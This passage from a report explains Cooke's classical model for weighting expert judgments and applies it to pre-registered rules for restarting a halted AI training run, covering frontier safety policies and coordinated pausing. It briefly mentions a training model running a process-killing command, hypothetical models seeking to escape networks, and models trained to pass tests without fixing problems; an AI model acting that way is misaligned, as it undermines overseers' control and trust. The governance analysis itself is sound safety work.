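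Cooke left the distance between an expert's estimate and the true value out of the calibration score because its meaning depends on the unit. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, explain that this makes it very hard to combine errors across questions. An error of ten is trivial for the distance in metres between two cities but disastrous for a percentage. Counting how many true values fall in each of the expert's ranges works for any unit. It also suits the purpose of the elicitation, since someone setting a safety margin needs to know how far to trust the expert's 95% value. But it can favour answers that a reader would consider worse. In a study of Dutch office rents, equal weighting gave 50% values slightly closer to the true rents than performance weighting did, yet it had a much lower calibration score because only four of the 16 true values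 were above its 50% values.

### The information score

A well-calibrated expert can still give answers too vague to be useful. A builder who always answered "between a day and two years" would rarely be wrong, but he would not help the family decide about the party. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a flat background distribution, which spreads probability evenly over a fixed interval.

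The analyst sets that interval by taking the lowest and highest quantiles that anyone on the panel gave, including the true value if it is known, and extending the interval by 10% of its width at each end. For each question,

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the interval's width that the expert's four ranges take up. An expert's information score is the average over the questions. If the answers differ by factors of thousands, as estimates of very rare failures may, analysts usually measure the widths on a logarithmic scale.

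For the kitchen, the builders' values run from 8 to 60 days, so the extended interval runs from 2.8 to 65.2 days. The first builder (8, 12 and 20 days) gets an information score of 1.28, the second (10, 20 and 40) gets 0.47, and the third (15, 30 and 60) gets 0.16. The first builder's score is eight times the third's, although only the third has seen the damp wall. The score reflects only how much an expert claims to know, and anyone can raise it by choosing quantiles closer together.

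An answer can be concentrated even if its range is wide. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane compare an expert who says 40, 50 and 60 with one who says 15, 17 and 75. The two experts get almost the same information score because the second puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. An expert's score also depends on the rest of the panel's answers. If one member gives an extremely high answer, the interval widens and everyone else gets a higher information score.

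### From two scores to one answer

The weight of an expert is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off, written α:

weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. In the pooled distribution, the probability of any outcome is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Cooke calls this distribution the "decision maker", but the term does not refer to the official who makes the decision.

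If B is twice as informative as A, and the cut-off is low enough to keep both, A still gets 99.6% of the weight. To match A's weight, B would have to be about 460 times as informative. In Hanea and Nane's sample of 322 experts from earlier studies, the highest information score was only about 15 times the lowest. The calibration score therefore nearly always outweighs the information score, which matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated. This prevents an overconfident expert from gaining influence by giving very narrow ranges.

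Suppose that each builder has also estimated how long ten other kitchens took. The first has B's record, the second has the 2, 3, 4, 1 split, and the third has A's record. Multiplying their calibration scores by their information scores for the flooded kitchen gives weights of about 1%, 52% and 47%. The second builder gets slightly more weight than the third because his information score is three times as high. Equal weighting gave a 55% chance that the kitchen would be ready within 20 days. These weights give 36%, mainly because the first builder's estimate of 95% now has almost no effect.

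Item weights use each expert's information score on the particular question, so an expert who knows less about one question can reduce his influence on it by giving wider ranges. Global weights use the average information score from the calibration questions, so each expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights depend on experts judging correctly when to widen their ranges. Cooke and Goossens report anecdotal evidence that item weights work better as experts get more training. In practice, analysts use global weights unless item weights do markedly better.

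Either kind can be optimised by choosing the cut-off. The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as α, pools the experts who reach it, and scores the pooled distribution on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then chooses the α that gives the highest product of calibration and information. Setting α to zero keeps everyone and gives the non-optimised version. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens review, optimising gave one expert all the weight. Because the analyst chooses α on the same questions that produce the scores, a high score for the pooled distribution does not show that weighting improves the answers to new questions.

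The cut-off also gives experts a reason to state what they believe, as Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. An analyst could instead search for the weights that made the pooled distribution score highest, but those weights often have little to do with how well each expert did. In the office-rent study, the best result would have come from combining the best-calibrated portfolio manager with the third-best and leaving out the second-best. An expert who expected this might give answers he didn't believe. With the cut-off, an expert maximises his expected weight over a long run of questions only by stating his true beliefs.

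The guarantee of honesty holds over a long run of questions and is weaker with only ten. An expert who knew all ten answers could score 0.55 by giving ranges that contained every answer, or 0.83 by missing two on purpose, though experts are unlikely to try this.

Clients often ask how an expert can deserve a weight of zero. Cooke replies that a smaller group already captures what these experts know, so they are not rejected. This is true when the experts share the same knowledge. But if the third builder had done badly on the other ten kitchens, a cut-off could remove the only estimate that accounted for the damp wall. Experts with zero weight still have some influence through the interval used for the information scores. In one study of ice sheets, removing an expert with zero weight from the panel altogether reduced the pooled calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

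### How much can depend on one answer

The score in the table is 0.31 instead of A's 0.83 only because one true value fell just below the 5% value rather than just above it. The lower score is not a sign of poor judgment, since a perfectly calibrated expert would have three or more of ten true values outside the 5% to 95% range about 7% of the time. In the kitchen example, the second builder's early miss might be a job that finished a day sooner than his 5% value. If that job had taken two days longer, his score would equal A's, his weight would rise from 52% to 74%, and the pooled chance of a kitchen within 20 days would rise from 36% to 43%, even though nothing about the flooded kitchen had changed.

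Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such differences. With ten questions, the chi-square curve is a poor approximation, and they suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good. The score is much better at separating A from B than at ranking two reasonably good experts. But the weighting formula uses the exact scores, so if two equally informative experts score 0.83 and 0.39, the first gets more than twice the weight of the second, even though both are well calibrated by Hanea and Nane's standard.

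This matters because short tests and low scores are both common. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed 45 studies that each had seven to 21 calibration questions, with a median of ten. Of the 453 experts, 75% had calibration scores below 0.05.

Adding questions helps only if they provide separate evidence. The chi-square calculation assumes that the true values fall into the ranges independently, and Calleo shows how it can mislead when they don't. Suppose experts estimate how many terrorist attacks occurred in each of eight regions in one year, and attacks surged worldwide that year. Many true values will then exceed the experts' 95% values. A well-calibrated expert was surprised only once, by the surge, but the formula counts several separate failures.

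In Calleo's simulations, 3% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on ten independent questions. This rose to 14% on ten strongly related questions and 68% on 100. Adding related questions made the problem worse because a single surprise affected many of them. Questions drawn from one company's logs over a single month could easily be related in this way.

An analyst can correct the score by reducing N to the effective number of independent questions, but that number is hard to estimate. If the true values all come out higher than an expert thought, the expert may be biased or the year may have been unusual, and an analyst can't fully distinguish the two from one set of answers. In a study of political violence, Calleo estimated that 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and other reasonable assumptions gave between eight and 15. Before the correction, all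 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, and optimised weighting gave one of them 98% of the weight. The correction raised the scores considerably, but the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated.

A fairer score does not necessarily give better weights. When Calleo used the corrected scores to pool simulated experts' answers to new questions, the pooled answers were about as good as with the original scores or slightly worse. The original formula scored everyone too low when the questions were related, but it still took most of the weight away from the experts who were clearly worse.

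## Does weighting experts by performance improve the answer?

Calibration questions can identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, but this doesn't show that weighting experts by their scores gives better answers to new questions than weighting them equally. Cooke and his collaborators have produced most of the evidence that it does, and several outsiders dispute that claim.

### Poor experts and good averages

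In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) collected 49 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2019, on subjects from volcanoes and airport safety to food prices after Brexit. The panels had four to 21 members, and nearly half of the studies asked ten calibration questions. Only 133 of the 516 experts (26%) had a calibration score of at least 0.05, the usual threshold for passing. About one in twenty perfectly calibrated experts would fail by chance, or more if the questions were related, but far fewer than three-quarters would. Most panels still had one or two members who passed, and the best score on a panel was generally at least 10,000 times the worst.

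Overconfidence is a good reason to test experts but a weaker reason to weight them, because the average of many overconfident answers can be well calibrated. If the experts' narrow ranges lie in different places, the pooled range is wide. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the scores for 33 of these studies. The equally weighted pool passed the 5% test in 32, and the pool with optimised global weights passed in 31. So an analyst usually has two acceptable pools to choose from, one wider than the other.

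Performance weighting had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weighting in all but one of the 33 studies. But these scores overstate how well it does, because they come from the same questions that were used to set the weights and the cut-off.

### Testing the weights on other questions

The ideal check would be to compare the two pools on the target questions once the answers are known. Analysts can seldom wait that long, so they use cross-validation. They set the experts' weights using some of the calibration questions and score both pools on the rest.

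For a study with ten questions, Colson and Cooke used eight to set the experts' weights and the other two to score the pools. They did this for all 45 ways of picking the eight and averaged the scores. They used 80% of the questions to set the weights because weights based on only a few questions vary widely and hardly resemble the original study's weights.

When Cooke and colleagues applied this test to all 49 studies, performance weighting had the better combined score in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 42 or more wins would be less than one in five million. Performance weighting's combined score averaged 1.63 times that of equal weighting (geometric mean). The advantage was much larger on the questions that set the weights. In the 33 earlier studies, the average ratio was 3.36 on those questions and 1.44 under cross-validation.

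Results also varied widely around the average. In a study of flight-crew errors, performance weighting scored more than seven times as high as equal weighting. In a San Diego study of surgical procedures, it scored higher than equal weighting on the original questions but less than half as high under cross-validation. Performance weighting helped most when the panel included an excellent expert. The ratio of its score to that of equal weighting averaged 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was not.

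Colson and Cooke suggest analysts could run the test within each study and fall back on equal weights if performance weighting does worse. A restart panel could do this too, provided it adopted the rule before anyone saw the answers.

### What narrower ranges mean for the upper tail

Performance weighting was less well calibrated than equal weighting, with an average calibration score under cross-validation of 0.43 against 0.54. Its combined score was higher because its distributions were narrower. In the 33 earlier studies, its information score was about double that of equal weighting. Multiplying 0.43 by two and dividing by 0.54 gives 1.6, close to the overall ratio of the combined scores.

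The gap between 0.43 and 0.54 is small compared with the differences between individual experts, whose scores vary by factors of thousands, but it may still matter. In a study with ten calibration questions, the pool is tested on only two questions at a time, and a perfectly calibrated pool would average 0.56. We would expect an average of 0.54 if about 12% of the true values fell outside the pool's 5% to 95% ranges, close to the intended 10%, and an average of 0.43 if about 25% did. This conversion is rough because it assumes that the misses are evenly split between the two ends of the ranges and that the 50% values are unbiased, and because about half of the studies did not have ten questions.

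Suppose a restart panel estimates how many minutes will pass between a serious alert and staff stopping the training run. The experts' combined estimate has a 50% value of 60 minutes under either weighting, but its 95% value is 180 minutes with equal weights and 120 with performance weights. If the rule permits a restart only when the 95% value is below 150 minutes, only the performance-weighted estimate meets it. But if a quarter of true values fall outside the 5% to 95% ranges that performance weighting produces, half of them above, the chance of a delay longer than 120 minutes is about one in eight rather than the estimated one in twenty.

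In the combined score, doubling the information score fully offsets halving the calibration score. That trade may be sensible for someone forecasting food prices, who gains little from a range that covers every plausible outcome. An official trying to avoid a rare disaster might refuse it. Colson and Cooke list the information measure's insensitivity to the tails among its advantages, but this official cares about the tails. Hemming and colleagues point out that avoiding surprises outside the 90% range is not the classical model's main purpose. A safety panel could also count how often true values exceeded each pool's 95% value, though ten questions would give only a crude answer.

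Wide ranges also have a drawback. If equal weighting gives a 95% value of several days because one panellist is very uncertain, no realistic safeguard will pass, and the officials may start to ignore the panel.

Performance weighting does seem to bring the 50% values closer to the truth, although the classical model's scoring doesn't reward this. Cooke and colleagues report that the model's 50% values were 58% closer than those from equal weighting, but equal weighting here meant a simple average of the experts' 50% values, which is a poor way to combine answers. Equal weighting of the full distributions was itself 29% closer than that average, which leaves an advantage of about 22% from the performance weights (1.58 / 1.29).

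### Whether the differences between experts are noise

Weighting can help only if some experts are consistently better than others. Differences in their performance might instead come from good and bad days or a lucky choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues call this explanation the random expert hypothesis, and they tested it by randomly reassigning answers among the experts in each panel.

The researchers created made-up experts by shuffling the real experts' answers to each of the ten questions and giving one answer per question to each made-up expert. Each made-up expert therefore had a mix of answers from several real people. The researchers scored these experts as usual and repeated the process 1,000 times for each study.

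If the differences between experts are only luck, the real panel should score about the same as the scrambled ones. If one expert is reliably good and another reliably overconfident, scrambling spreads the bad answers around, and hardly anyone in the scrambled panel scores well. The real panel's average calibration score beat the median scrambled panel in 42 of the 49 studies, compared with about 25 expected by luck. It beat 95% of the scrambled panels in 20 studies, compared with two or three expected by luck. The researchers calculated that if the differences were only noise, the chance of results this extreme would be less than one in 200 billion. They also estimated that about 22% of the panels might fit the noise hypothesis.

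This is strong evidence that experts differ consistently within a set of calibration questions. Some of that consistency may still depend on which questions were asked. In Calleo's terrorism example, where attacks surged worldwide in one year, an expert who habitually gave high numbers would look accurate on every region. Scrambling would detect a real difference between that expert and the rest, but the difference might disappear the following year.

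### Clemen's challenge and the tests that followed

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked how well the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights, and whether it encourages experts to be honest about each individual question. To test the first, he left out one calibration question at a time, set the weights on the others, and scored the pools on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant.

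Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them, but argued that the design is biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives an 80% probability of heads and the other gives 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the pool gives heads 50%. If the test leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the second's weight, and the pool's probability of tails drops to 32%. The test then scores the pool on the missing tail. Leaving out a head causes the same problem in reverse, so the pool does badly on every toss.

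Cooke is right about the direction of this bias. It should also affect the 80% test, because experts who did badly on the missing questions look better there too. That test may therefore understate how well performance weighting does. The coin example is little guide to the size of the bias in real studies, because it uses a different weighting formula and its experts hold opposite views.

Cooke ran his own test on 13 studies with at least 16 usable questions each. He set the weights on one half of the questions and scored the pools on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He puts the probability of doing this well by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.005, which is still low, but the comparisons are not fully independent because the two from each study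 share the same experts.

Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, also left out one question at a time. Colson and Cooke report that this analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference between the two kinds of weights, whereas Lin and Cheng's earlier analysis of 28 studies had favoured performance weighting. Colson and Cooke also say that Lin and Cheng's figures differ considerably from those that Cooke's own software produces. The largest effort before 2017 was by Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues, who tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies. One of those colleagues, Thomas Mazzuchi, later co-wrote the 2019 analysis with Cooke.

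| Who ran the test | How they split the questions | Result for performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | Left out one at a time | Better in 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Two halves | Better in 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Lin and Cheng | Left out one at a time | No significant difference in 40 studies |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | Better in 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | Weights from 80% | Better in 26 of 33 studies |
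| Cooke and colleagues | Weights from 80% | Better in 42 of 49 studies |

The results in these rows can't be added together, because the tests reuse many of the same studies. The last row includes all 33 studies from the row above it. The clearly favourable results come from Cooke and people who have worked with him, and the two outside tests used a design that puts his method at a disadvantage. If an outside group repeated the 80% test with its own code, the result would be stronger evidence than another favourable count from Cooke's collaborators.

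Hemming and colleagues made a smaller comparison by applying Cooke's weights to the eight groups in their Great Barrier Reef study. The performance-weighted and equally weighted pools had nearly the same calibration, but the optimised weights gave narrower ranges and therefore better combined scores. They concluded that performance weights can help but that there is "no guarantee" they will. They scored the pools on the same questions they had used to set the weights, so their comparison also favours Cooke's method somewhat.

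### The case for equal weights

In 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in the journal *Risk Analysis* that weighting experts unequally was unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is hard to find. A measure is reliable if another ten questions would rank the experts in much the same way, and valid if it captures the knowledge needed to answer the target question. An engineer might estimate the length of past network outages very well but have no idea what a new AI model will do.

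Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, complained that extensive public data on experts' performance had played no role in Bolger and Rowe's evaluation. Bolger and Rowe (2015) replied in the subtitle of *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experimental evidence will determine whether unequal weighting is useful.

Cooke has the stronger argument on reliability. Unreliable weights would not keep improving the answers to questions left out of the calculation, even by less than they did on the original questions. His data are much weaker against the objection about validity, because the left-out questions come from the same set as the questions used to set the weights, and the same analyst wrote them all. If every calibration question is about network outages, cross-validation can show only that the weights work for network outages. To find out whether they also work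 for an AI model's behaviour, researchers would need target questions about that behaviour whose answers later become known.

Robert Winkler and three co-authors raised further doubts about performance weights in a 2018 working paper on averaging probability forecasts. The statistical argument for equal weights is that estimating any others introduces error. Economists have often found that a simple average of forecasts beats weighted averages that should do better in theory. One explanation is that the weights must be estimated from limited data, and the errors in them reduce accuracy more than weighting improves it. In the kitchen example, a single job that finished slightly late instead of early would have raised the second builder's weight from 52% to 74%. Clemen compared equal weights to an index fund, which stock-market gurus never seem to beat.

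Cooke and colleagues reply that equal weighting assumes the random expert hypothesis, so their scrambled panels refute both. But someone can accept that experts differ and still favor equal weighting because they doubt that ten questions are enough to measure by how much. Cross-validation answers that doubt better, because any errors in the weights lower performance weighting's score. In those tests, performance weighting does better on the combined score, but equal weighting still does better on calibration.

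Colson and Cooke also point to the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a five-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The team selected its best forecasters by their record, in effect giving about 98% of the participants a weight of zero. But it had more than 3,000 people to choose from. On a panel of ten security engineers, leaving out nine could remove most of what the panel knows.

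### When not to combine

M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has run many elicitations on energy and climate, objects to pooling experts' answers at all when their disagreement comes from different theories of how something works. He recommends running the analysis separately with each expert's answers to see whether the disagreement affects the decision.

Suppose half of a restart panel thinks models escape only through accidental gaps in the network, and puts the chance of an escape at 1%. The other half thinks models will actively look for a way out, and puts it at 30%. Equal weighting gives 15.5%, which nobody on the panel believes. If the limit is 0.5%, both camps would keep the run halted despite their disagreement. If the limit is 5%, the decision depends entirely on which theory is right, and an official who saw only the pooled figure would not know this.

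Cooke pools experts' answers to reach a rational consensus on one answer. Pooling also tends to beat relying on a single expert. In the 33 studies, the combined score of the performance-weighted pool was on average 1.83 times that of the best expert, although this was measured on the same questions that set the weights. Neither point helps an official who needs to know that the panel has split into two camps. A panel can serve both purposes by publishing the individual answers next to the pooled one, since the classical model already requires the analyst to keep them.

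### Averaging quantiles or averaging distributions

"Equal weights" can refer to two different calculations. The kitchen estimate of 55% came from averaging the builders' probabilities for the same number of days. An analyst could instead average the builders' days for the same probability. Their 5% values of 8, 10 and 15 days average 11 days, their 50% values of 12, 20 and 30 days average about 21, and their 95% values of 20, 40 and 60 days average 40.

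Averaging the quantiles is easier to calculate than averaging the distributions, but it produces a much narrower distribution. Averaging the distributions gives a 5% value of about 8 days and a 95% value of about 55. It also gives a 14% chance that the kitchen takes more than 40 days, compared with 5% from averaging the quantiles, mainly because the third builder thinks such a delay quite likely.

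This is because averaging quantiles also averages the widths of the ranges. The builders' 5% to 95% ranges are 12, 30 and 45 days wide, so the combined range is 29 days wide. It would be just as wide if all three builders had agreed on the middle of the range, so their disagreement adds nothing to the stated uncertainty. In an extreme example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth.

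Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler suggested in 2013 that averaging experts' quantiles might be better than averaging their distributions. This could be true if the experts' own ranges were already wide enough and averaging their distributions made the pooled range too wide. Experts as overconfident as those in Cooke's database don't meet that condition. Quantile averaging failed the 5% test in 18 of the 33 studies. Hemming and colleagues, whose IDEA protocol commonly averages quantiles, also found in their own data that it tended to produce ranges that were too narrow. In the typical group, 77% of the true values fell inside the 90% ranges, compared with 85% for the other methods. Questions whose true answer was zero may have exaggerated the problem, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for them.

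If a restart procedure specifies only "equal weights", the analyst can still choose between an averaging method that gives a 5% chance of a long delay and one that gives 14%. Averaging the distributions is the safer choice for a decision about rare harms.

### Removing one expert or one question

Cooke routinely removes experts and questions one at a time to check whether the result depends on any one of them. He reports that with ten questions, dropping one often changes the pool's calibration score by a factor of two or three. The experts' weights can change even more, and in a 2018 ice-sheet panel several swung between zero and one. Cross-validation is therefore better evidence for the general method than for any particular set of weights.

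De Nooy's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Robustness and Discrepancy Analysis in Expert Judgment Studies*, repeated this check on 49 studies. When she removed one expert at a time, the calibration score was least stable for the equally weighted pool and most stable for optimised item weights, on her main measure. Optimised weighting gives many experts no weight, so removing one expert usually changes little. Removing an expert who holds all the weight would change the result completely, but averaging over all the removals hides this.

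De Nooy also found that pools from larger panels were more stable, most clearly in two studies she lists with 32 and 48 experts. In the 2019 list, no panel has more than 21 experts, and 32 and 48 are the numbers of calibration questions in two of the studies. If she swapped the two counts, her most stable results are evidence for longer tests rather than larger panels. When she removed questions, pools with item weights became more stable from about 17 questions upwards, while pools with global weights showed no clear trend.

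All of these checks measure changes in the pool's calibration score. An official deciding on a restart would care more about changes in the answer to the target question, such as whether the 95% value for the time to stop a run stays below 150 minutes whichever expert or question the analyst removes. The panel's files contain everything needed to calculate this.

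## Writing the criteria and the decision rule in advance

After a panel answers, an analyst still has to decide how to weight the experts, whether to average quantiles or distributions, and whether to leave anyone out. Several options are usually defensible, so an analyst who wants training to resume can pick one that allows it and still justify the choice. Pre-registration removes this freedom by recording the questions, methods and decision rule, with a date, before anyone knows the answers. The decision rule specifies which pooled results permit a restart.

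### One panel and two possible decisions

Suppose a training run may restart if the pooled probability that the yearly rate of serious incidents exceeds a stated limit is below 10%. Five experts put that probability at 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 40%, but nobody has specified how to pool their answers.

| Method | Pooled probability | Restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14% | No |
| Median | 5% | Yes |
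| Weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 | 2.6% | Yes |
| Average without the highest and lowest answers | 9.3% | Yes |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 7.5% | Yes |

All five methods have respectable uses. Delphi studies often report the median, and the unequal weights could come from a calibration test in which the two most worried experts scored below the cut-off. But whoever chooses the method after seeing the answers also chooses the outcome. Here, four of the methods would allow a restart and only one would keep the run halted. That imbalance is typical of questions about small risks. When most answers are close to zero, a worried expert can raise the average much further than a confident one can lower it, so equal weighting tends to give the highest figure.

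The method also determines who can block a restart. With equal weights, one expert who answers 50% or more keeps the run halted whatever the other four say. With the median, three of the five have to answer 10% or more to keep it halted. Officials should prefer equal weights if they fear that the panel will ignore the one person who has noticed a flaw, and the median if they fear that one member will exaggerate to stop the project. They can debate this honestly before the elicitation, when none of them knows who the lone expert will be.

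Even the choice between "below 10%" and "10% or below" can determine whether a restart is allowed. If the most worried expert had said 20% instead of 40%, the average would be exactly 10%, and only the second wording would allow a restart.

### What has to be on record

The target question has to be worded so that two people reading the same logs would agree on the answer. "Serious incident" is too vague, since readers could disagree about whether the process-killing command that OpenAI rated low in severity counts as one. A better definition would cover any unauthorised attempt by a model in training to contact an outside system, delete data or stop other programs, whether or not it succeeds. Some cases will still be borderline, so the record should name the person who settles them, preferably someone the company doesn't employ.

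"Yearly rate" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the underlying rate or the number of incidents in a given year. If incidents happen at random at an underlying rate of two a year, a year has about a 14% chance of having none and about the same chance of having four or more. Nobody can observe the underlying rate, so people could dispute it indefinitely. They can settle a question about the number of incidents logged in the 12 months after the restart. But a company that monitors less will also log fewer incidents, so the record has to specify the monitoring too.

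The experts need an evidence cut-off, a date after which no new material goes to the panel, so that they all judge the same test results and list of safeguards. A company that controlled this date could set it early to exclude a test it expected to go badly. One remedy is to list the tests that must be complete before the panel answers. Another is to require a new round if an incident comes to light between the cut-off and the restart.

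The organiser should also record who the experts are, or how they will be chosen, and what happens if one drops out. If the expert who answered 40% fell ill before the final round, the equally weighted average of the other four would be 7.5%, and training could resume. Removing that answer as an outlier would have the same effect. An organiser might reasonably exclude an answer if the expert misread the question, but being far from the others is a poor reason, since that expert may be the only one who knows about the flaw. If the analyst plans to use performance weights, the record should also include the calibration questions, the cut-off and the fallback for a panel on which everybody scores badly.

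A decision rule also has to cover what happens after a refusal. Suppose that, because panels differ, each new panel has a 20% chance of giving a figure below the limit even if the safeguards have not changed. A company that convened five independent panels would have a 67% chance of getting at least one favourable result. The rule could require a specific change to the safeguards before anyone may ask again, and the publication of every earlier result.

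Someone will eventually have to depart from the plan. Each departure needs a record of the date, the reason, who approved it and whether that person had seen any of the experts' answers. The analyst should also calculate the result under the original plan, so that readers can see whether the change affected the decision.

Some of this material will be confidential, because a public list of safeguards could help an attacker. The company could deposit the full document with an outside body, or publish the document's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a word. Readers can later use the hash to check that the document is unchanged, but not to judge whether the plan was any good.

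### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have long experience with fixing criteria in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register the main outcome in advance, only two of 25 (8%) did. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. Without registration, their researchers could have presented that outcome as the main one.

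This is a before-and-after comparison, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary care for heart disease improved over the same decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither changes in how often trials used placebos nor changes in industry funding explained the trend.

Psychologists have a stricter form of registration called a registered report. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers have any results, so a disappointing result cannot prevent publication. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because somebody doubted them,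 but the figure was still only 50% among those that tested something new.

Neither comparison involved expert panels. But an analyst who chooses a pooling method after seeing the experts' answers can pick the one that gives a preferred result, just as researchers can when they choose among outcomes after seeing the data. Researchers also have a stake in their results, and a company with an idle training run has a larger stake in the panel's result.

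Researchers often depart from registered plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a journal's badge for pre-registration. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. In medicine, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in leading journals with their registered outcomes as part of the COMPare project. They found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

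Registration did not stop these researchers from changing their plans, but it let outsiders detect the changes. That works only if someone compares the final report with the plan. For a restart, that person should be appointed before the halt begins, because there may be little time between the panel's answer and the resumption of training.

### When AI companies stop and when they restart

AI companies already set some rules in advance in their frontier safety policies, which list the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 such policies as of December 2025. Nine include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting its development. None of the nine elements METR tracks is a condition for resuming. A promise to halt until adequate safeguards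 are in place does imply one, but the condition is vague unless the policy defines "adequate". In the survey's March edition, METR noted that there was no consensus or clear framework for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

The triggers are vague too. Most companies ask whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help to people without much scientific training who want to make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, acknowledges that developers have to judge what counts as significant, and that it is unclear which combination of evidence would be enough to decide. But a trigger at least describes something testable. For example, OpenAI's concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021.

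OpenAI's condition for ending a halt is much less specific. Under its Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must stop developing it until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not set out that standard, so OpenAI can meet the condition by writing the standard itself. Critics called this condition circular after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had restored access to its long-running model. They objected that even if the company followed its review process perfectly, outsiders would learn nothing, because it had never published the standard it was applying. They asked companies to publish restart criteria before deciding whether to restart. OpenAI partly did so in September, when it announced what would end the pause but not how much red-teaming would be enough.

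Experts on AI policy have also paid more attention to triggers than to resumption. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold, and that companies should not set thresholds alone. Most wanted companies to disclose a breach, but they did not agree on what else a company should do after one. Several statements were about when to pause development, but none was about when to resume it.

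### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for what happens between a halt and a restart, and it predates most of these policies. It has five steps. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. Other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work. The developer, perhaps with outside help, then contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold.

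Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold higher than the danger threshold that caused the pause, so that the model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. This helps because developers can train a model to pass a particular test without removing the underlying problem. A model that returns to just inside the old limit would also stay halted. In the five-expert example, a regulator might halt training when the pooled probability reaches 10% and allow a restart only after it falls below 5%, so that small changes in the estimate don't repeatedly stop and restart the run.

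They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who can say that the threshold has been reached.

| Version | Why developers pause | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with the same auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | Law | A regulator, advised by the auditor |

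Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. It could also reduce the risk that an agreement among competitors to stop work would break antitrust law. But Alaga and Schuett expect developers to resist giving one auditor so much power, especially if the auditor has to make subjective judgments.

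Alaga and Schuett's scheme requires such judgments because it leaves open which safeguards are adequate and how well a developer must understand the dangerous capability before resuming. They expect each case to need an overall assessment of technical, social and organisational factors, and say that the decision-maker "will likely need discretion". With a registered elicitation, the decision-maker would still have discretion but would exercise much of it earlier. The auditor would choose the questions, the panel and the limit before the halt, then either accept the result or record a reason for departing from it. A developer might find that easier to accept than an auditor who can simply say no.

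### Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge

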